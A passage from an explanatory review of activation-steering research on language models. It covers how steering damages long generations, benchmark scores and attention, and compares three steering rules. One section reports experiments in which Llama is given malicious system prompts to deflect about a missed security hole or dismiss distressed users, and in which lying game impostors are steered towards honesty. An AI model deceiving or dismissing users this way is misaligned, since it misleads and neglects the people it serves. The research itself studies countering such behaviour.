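Each passage starts from the text of the earlier ones, so damage should spread through the text and not through a steered cache. To measure this effect, Wei and colleagues had the unsteered model continue sequences of ten consecutive passages. The continuations were clean 82 per cent of the time after ten clean passages, but only 28 per cent of the time after ten degenerate ones.

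A simplified calculation shows what such feedback does to a small amount of damage. Suppose the share of bad continuations rises in a straight line from 18 to 72 per cent as the context gets worse. In a long story, the share p of bad passages then settles where

p = 0.18 + 0.54p

which gives p ≈ 0.39. If steering spoils an extra 5 passages in every 100, whatever the context, the equation becomes p = 0.23 + 0.54p, and p rises to 0.50. The feedback has turned 5 percentage points of direct damage into 11. The real unsteered share was 50 per cent, not 39, so the straight line is only an approximation. Still, it suggests that the direct damage from steering was smaller than the gaps of 8 and 15 points in the table.

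The drift mattered even more over longer runs. Wei and colleagues let some stories run for 8,464 passages, or up to 1.3 million tokens. Between 79 and 92 per cent of the passages were degenerate, both in runs without steering and in those with adaptive steering.

### Rejecting bad passages

The feedback also means that removing a bad passage early should protect later ones. Wei and colleagues trained a second probe to recognise degenerate text from the model's activations, and added it to adaptive steering. At each step, they discarded the candidates the probe flagged, about three of the eight, and chose among the rest based on their weather content. In the rare cases when the probe flagged all eight, they kept the least degenerate one.

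In the runs of 8,464 passages, rejection reduced the share of degenerate passages from between 79 and 92 per cent to between 19 and 50 per cent. The same language-model judge had labelled the probe's training passages, so the remaining text could still contain faults that the judge tends to miss.

Rejection made the weather harder to control, and the correlation with the target fell from 0.96 to 0.79 in the runs of 529 passages. The drop came mainly from calm scenes. The weather probe tended to score passages that had drifted from the story as calm, so adaptive steering had been using them to meet calm targets. After rejection removed these passages, few suitable candidates remained.

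Discarding bad text also helped without any steering. In the experiment with ten-passage contexts, the unsteered model could try again up to eight times whenever the probe flagged its continuation. On contexts with at least two degenerate passages, this raised the share of clean continuations by 14.6 percentage points. Steering the new attempts away from degenerate text gave no further benefit. When Wei and colleagues applied the same steering vector all the time, without the probe, the gain was 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

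Stronger corrective steering made the text worse. In this test, the judge rated 83 per cent of unsteered continuations of degenerate passages as clean. With corrective steering, that fell to 78 per cent at a strength of 0.05 times the activation's length and to 10 per cent at 0.5 times. Judged by the probe's scores, however, strong steering at the middle layers appeared to remove the degeneration. The vector had changed the activations that the probe measures without repairing the text.

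## Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests

A steered model can write fluent text and still get more questions wrong. Results differ on how often this happens. Panickssery and colleagues saw no significant effect on their shortened MMLU, and five of the six models in Angular Steering stayed close to their unsteered benchmark scores, but in other experiments scores fell by 16 points or more. Much of the difference comes from how strongly the experimenters steered, which tokens they steered and how they scored the answers.

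### Raising the strength until the model fails

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, tested Gemma-2-2B at steering strengths far beyond practical use. Their method compares the average sparse autoencoder features of texts with and without a concept. It drops features that are active almost everywhere or respond mainly to the marker at the start of a text, and keeps the strongest of the rest. It then computes a steering vector that should change those features by the desired amounts. On nine targets, including anger, praise and weddings, these vectors averaged 0.47 out of 1 for concept multiplied by coherence, compared with 0.22 for difference of means.

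The better vectors did not clearly preserve more capability than the others. Soo and colleagues compared four methods, and performance deteriorated at about the same strengths with all of them. Perplexity on 100 web texts began to rise noticeably at a strength of about 40. Accuracy on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question, stayed near its unsteered level at strengths below 50, fell steeply between 50 and 150, and ended near zero. A better vector may still help if it produces the concept at a lower strength.

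The threshold of 40, which Soo and colleagues suggest is universal, might be nearer 80 at a layer with activations twice as long. They scaled the vectors to the same length and added them at the same layer of one model, so the methods may share a threshold simply because they changed the activation by the same amount.

MMLU has four options per question, so a model that guessed would still get about 25 per cent right. The fall to near zero probably means that the model had stopped giving valid answers as well as losing knowledge.

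Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found much smaller losses. They steered towards and away from moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, and measured steering strength as a fraction of the average activation length at each layer. Their main experiments used strengths up to 0.2. To find where capability starts to decline, they extended the range to 0.4 in both directions and gave 11 models the same 2,000 MMLU questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for seven of the models.

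| Model | Layer | Unsteered | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, tuned | 28 | 79.10% | −0.15 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 14 | 62.90% | −2.85 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 14 | 60.25% | −0.65 | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 3 | 70.40% | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 18 | 68.90% | −5.20 | −2.15 | +0.05 | −1.30 |
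| Mistral-7B, tuned | 11 | 57.65% | −0.90 | −0.15 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 31 | 56.40% | −4.65 | −1.85 | −2.25 | −4.35 |

Up to a strength of 0.2, no model lost more than 2.25 points. At 0.4, the worst loss was 5.2 points, and several models' scores had hardly changed. The result for one of the other models, a tuned Qwen3-30B, is not evidence of robustness, because the model scored only 26.45 per cent without steering and its score had almost no room to fall.

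Yu and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models withstand steering better than base models. However, they chose the layer separately for each model, based on how well steering changed its moral judgements. They steered the tuned Qwen2.5-7B at layer 3 and its base version at layer 18, and the two Mistral versions at layers 11 and 31. They steered both versions of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 14, and the tuned model's scores fell more. The choice of layer could therefore explain the difference just as well as the tuning.

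The vector's direction also affects scores. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Yu and colleagues also steered with a sum of ten sparse autoencoder features that resembled the moral concept. At a strength of 0.2, this lowered the score by about 3.4 points whether they steered toward or away from the concept, compared with 0.6 points or less for the difference of means. They added the two vectors at nearby layers, 16 and 14, so the choice of layer is a less likely explanation.

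Yu and colleagues' results differ from those of Soo and colleagues partly because of the scoring. Yu and colleagues counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's answer. A model whose most probable next word was "wedding" would still get credit if C was the correct option and the most probable of the four letters. This method measures whether the model still favours the correct option, but not whether it would still have answered the question.

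### Three steering rules for longer answers

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested both written answers and capability on the same steered models. They gave Llama-3.3-70B malicious system prompts and used steering to counteract them. In one scenario, the model plays a code reviewer who missed a security hole, and it is instructed to deflect when the user asks about it. Steering towards honesty should make it admit the mistake. In others, the model is instructed to be dismissive to people in distress, and steering should restore its compassion.

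For each trait, they trained a logistic regression classifier to separate good answers from bad ones by their average activations. The classifier supplies a direction u of length 1 and a boundary m. A token's position along the direction is ρ = h·u, and a position below m counts as misaligned. The average position of good answers is μ₊, their standard deviation is σ₊, and the average position of bad answers is μ₋. The three rules are

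fixed addition: h' = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)u, for every token

target: h' = h + (μ₊ + ασ₊ − ρ)u, only if ρ < m

mirror: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)u, only if ρ < m

Fixed addition is ordinary steering. The target rule moves every misaligned token to the same position, much as Ogasawara and colleagues set a trait to a chosen level. The mirror rule with α = 1 reflects each misaligned token across the boundary, so tokens farther below the boundary move farther.

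Suppose the boundary is at 0, good answers average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and bad answers average −2. With α = 1, the rules move three tokens as follows.

| Position before steering | Fixed addition | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The settings that worked best for honesty were far stronger, with α = 4 for fixed addition, 36 for the target rule and 4 for the mirror rule. At these settings, the token at −0.5 in the example would move to 15.5 under fixed addition, 20 under the target rule and 3.5 under the mirror rule. The target rule therefore makes small changes only to tokens above the boundary. It moves a token just below the boundary about as far as fixed addition does, or further.

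The table shows the results with every token steered, including those in the prompt. A language model rated honesty and compassion out of 100. Without steering, the maliciously prompted model scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion. The MMLU columns give the change in percentage points from the unsteered accuracy of 82.2 per cent.

| Rule | Honesty | MMLU, honesty vector | Compassion | MMLU, compassion vector |
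|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | 75 | about −13 | 78 | about −7 |
| Target | 77 | −16.4 | 75 | −3.9 |
| Mirror | 62 | −3.3 | 71 | −0.1 |

Herbster and colleagues' claim that fixed addition harms capability most holds for the compassion vector but not for the honesty vector, where the target rule lowered MMLU accuracy more. The mirror rule lowered accuracy least with both vectors, partly because it steered less effectively. Its honesty score was 15 points below the target rule's. Weaker settings of the other rules might also have preserved some accuracy.

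### Why one honesty setting lost 16 points

Herbster and colleagues attribute the large loss to the position of the honesty boundary. In Llama, the activations for ordinary text, such as an MMLU question, lie around or below this boundary. The target rule therefore treats them as dishonest and moves them all the way to the target, even though they need no correction. The mirror rule acts on the same tokens but moves those near the boundary only slightly, which fits its much smaller loss.

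Such an error is likely because the classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest answers about the model's own failures. Nothing in that training determined on which side of the boundary a chemistry question should fall. In Qwen3.6-27B, the target rule changed MMLU accuracy by only about 0.6 points with the honesty vector, which suggests that the rule itself isn't at fault. A more direct test would be to lower the boundary in Llama until ordinary text lies above it and check whether accuracy recovers.

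The loss of capability also makes another of their results harder to interpret. They steered the two impostors in *Among Us*, a game in which impostors win by lying to the crew, and the crew's share of wins rose from 49 per cent to 95 per cent with the target rule and to 80 per cent with the mirror rule. They attribute the rise to honesty because, they say, neither rule measurably reduces capability. But the target rule did reduce it with this honesty vector in Llama, so some of the rise to 95 per cent may have come from impostors playing badly. The mirror rule's 80 per cent is better evidence that honesty caused the rise.

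### Tests that need longer answers

Two further tests required full replies. MT-Bench has 80 conversations with follow-up questions, and a language model rates the replies from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval compares two models' replies to the same instructions and corrects for the judging model's preference for long replies. Herbster and colleagues used it to compare each steered model with its unsteered version, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no loss in quality.

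In Llama, the mirror rule stayed close to the unsteered scores on both tests. The target rule also stayed close with the compassion vector, but it scored lower on both tests with the honesty vector, as it had on MMLU. Fixed addition scored below the unsteered model at the settings in the table, and its scores collapsed at higher strengths. Broadly the same settings were therefore harmful across the tests.

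A later experiment on toxicity shows that a judge can rate text as coherent even when it is a poor reply to the instruction. With fixed addition at α = 3, Llama's answers to hostile prompts scored 85 out of 100 for non-toxicity and 90.5 for coherence, only three points below the coherence of the model with a benign prompt. On AlpacaEval, the win rate at the same strength was 6 per cent. Even at α = 1 it was only 37 per cent, while the target and mirror rules stayed between 44 and 53 per cent at every strength tested. Herbster and colleagues measured coherence at layer 26 and the win rate at layer 29, so part of the gap could come from the layer.

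### Which tokens the experimenter steers

Yu and colleagues steered only the last token of each prompt, while Herbster and colleagues steered the whole prompt. This probably explains part of the difference between their losses, since models tolerate much stronger steering at the last prompt token than at every prompt token.

Leaving the prompt unsteered can also weaken the effect of steering. When Herbster and colleagues applied fixed addition only to the tokens that Llama generated, coherence rose from 89 to 91, but the honesty score fell from 75 to 38. With the target rule, the honesty score fell from 77 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model begins to answer. They ran the capability tests only with every token steered, so the results don't show how much accuracy they would have preserved by steering only the generated tokens.

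Steering one token can still do considerable harm. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered the last prompt token to make models answer from a supplied passage rather than from what they learned in training. If the passage names the wrong author for a well-known novel, for example, the model should give that author. The researchers compared their own method, which changes only a few sparse autoencoder features, with SPARE, an existing method that can change more than 50 in a single layer.

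To choose those few, they strengthen one feature at a time and record which other features become more active. They keep the features that many others activate, from the layers up to the one where a single feature has the strongest effect. In Gemma-2-9B, this leaves eight features.

The table shows accuracy on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages. "Conflict" questions are those the unsteered model answered from memory, and "no conflict" questions are a separate set that it almost always answered correctly.

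| Model | Conflict, SPARE | Conflict, few features | No conflict, unsteered | No conflict, SPARE | No conflict, few features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.8% | 72.8% | 99.8% | 88.2% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8% | 50.7% | 99.0% | 84.5% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.5% | 79.3% | 100.0% | 76.8% | 99.2% |

SPARE lowered Gemma's score by 23 points on questions it had answered correctly, while steering with the few features lowered it by less than one point and resolved more conflicts. The number of steered tokens therefore doesn't reliably predict the damage without knowing the vector and its strength. The answers were short, so the test provides little evidence of how either method would affect an essay.

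### How steering can disturb attention

When Zhang and colleagues steered Gemma by strengthening one important feature, most attention heads in a later layer (units that each separately weight the words in the text) gave more weight to the correct answer in the passage. The same mechanism could explain some lost accuracy, because a vector meant to change tone or honesty may also shift attention away from the words needed to answer correctly.

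For each new token, a head computes a query q and compares it with the key kⱼ of every earlier token j. The attention that token j receives is proportional to

exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

where d is the number of entries in the query. If steering changes the query by δ, each score changes by δ·kⱼ/√d. Suppose the scores are 2 for the word "not" in a question and 0 for another word. Their shares of the attention are 88 and 12 per cent. If steering raises the second score by 3 and leaves the first alone, the shares become 27 and 73 per cent, and the model may answer as if "not" were absent.

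A possible remedy is a key-orthogonal projection, which removes the part of the query change that overlaps with the stored keys. If the keys lie along (1, 0) and steering changes the query by (3, 2), the projection leaves (0, 2), which doesn't affect the attention scores. But a query often has only 128 entries, and the keys of a longer prompt can span all 128 dimensions, so removing every overlap would remove the whole change. An experimenter would have to protect only the most important keys. The projection also doesn't undo changes that steering has already made to keys in the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the steering seems to work by changing attention, so a full projection would probably remove the benefit.

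### Steering a model's reasoning

Steering can also raise test scores, though the gain depends heavily on the model. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. One of their syllogisms concludes from "All apples are vegetations" and "All vegetations are institutions" that "Some apples are institutions". The argument is valid, but its implausible content misleads many models.

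The researchers generated about 16,000 such arguments and computed a steering vector as the difference in mean activations between those the model judged correctly and those whose content misled it. They added the vector at the last prompt token, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. The table shows results for prompts without worked examples. The content effect measures how much plausibility influences the model's judgements, so lower is better.

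| Model | Accuracy, unsteered → steered | Content effect, unsteered → steered | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% → 77.8% | 17.5 → 17.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3% → 85.3% | 7.1 → 7.1 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 | −1.5 |

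The smallest Llama gained 15 points, while two models gained nothing at any strength. Even the sign of the best strength differed between models.

These figures understate the risk of harm, because Valentino and colleagues report each model at its best steering strength, and the options included zero, meaning no steering. They defined "best" as the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect, which can favour a less accurate model. When the prompt contained worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 40.6 to 30.7 per cent at its "best" strength, which was chosen because the content effect fell by a slightly larger proportion. Since the task has only two possible answers, accuracy this low suggests that the model often gave neither.

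For models that didn't respond to a fixed steering strength, K-CAST sets the sign separately for each argument. It finds the training arguments with the most similar activations and sets the sign according to whether most of them are valid. This raised accuracy by up to 15 points. But the sign largely determines whether the model leans towards "valid" or "invalid", so K-CAST partly supplies the answer. The gain may be better evidence that the activations already contained information the model failed to use than that its reasoning improved.

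The vectors computed from syllogisms helped only partly on other reasoning tasks, and the results again varied between models. A gain on the task used to build a vector therefore may not carry over to other tasks, and a vector that is harmless in one model may be harmful in another.

### Whether a one-letter answer can reveal damage to a long one

A multiple-choice test can miss the damage from steering if the experimenter steers only the tokens that the model writes. The model chooses its first token from the activations of the prompt, before any steering. If that token is the letter of the answer, the score will be the same at every steering strength, even one that would turn a longer reply into gibberish.

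Even when steering does affect the answer letter, a multiple-choice test can miss a small risk of error per token. Suppose steering adds a 0.1 per cent chance, at every token, of an error from which the model doesn't recover. This would spoil about two of 2,000 one-letter answers, too few to notice, but 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent of answers that are 500 tokens long. Models do recover from some errors, so the real figure could be lower, but steering that lowers an MMLU score by only 0.1 points could still seriously damage long text.

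A vector that lowers MMLU scores less than another can still make the text more repetitive, as happened in the conversations that Herbster and colleagues recorded. With fixed addition in Llama, the honesty vector lowered the MMLU score by about 13 points, yet fewer than 5 per cent of the four-word sequences within each reply were repeats. The compassion vector lowered the score by only about 7 points, but repetition within replies rose from about 4 to 18 per cent over ten turns, and coherence declined. The honesty conversations had only five turns, so some of the difference may come from their length.

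A clear drop on MMLU is a useful warning, since a model that can no longer pick the right letter will probably also make mistakes in an essay. A stable score is much weaker evidence that steering did no harm, particularly if the experimenter steered one token and compared only the four answer letters. A worked problem tests more, because the model has to continue correctly from its own text, but the result also depends on the problem's difficulty. VERS, for example, reduced accuracy far more on hard problems than on easy ones.
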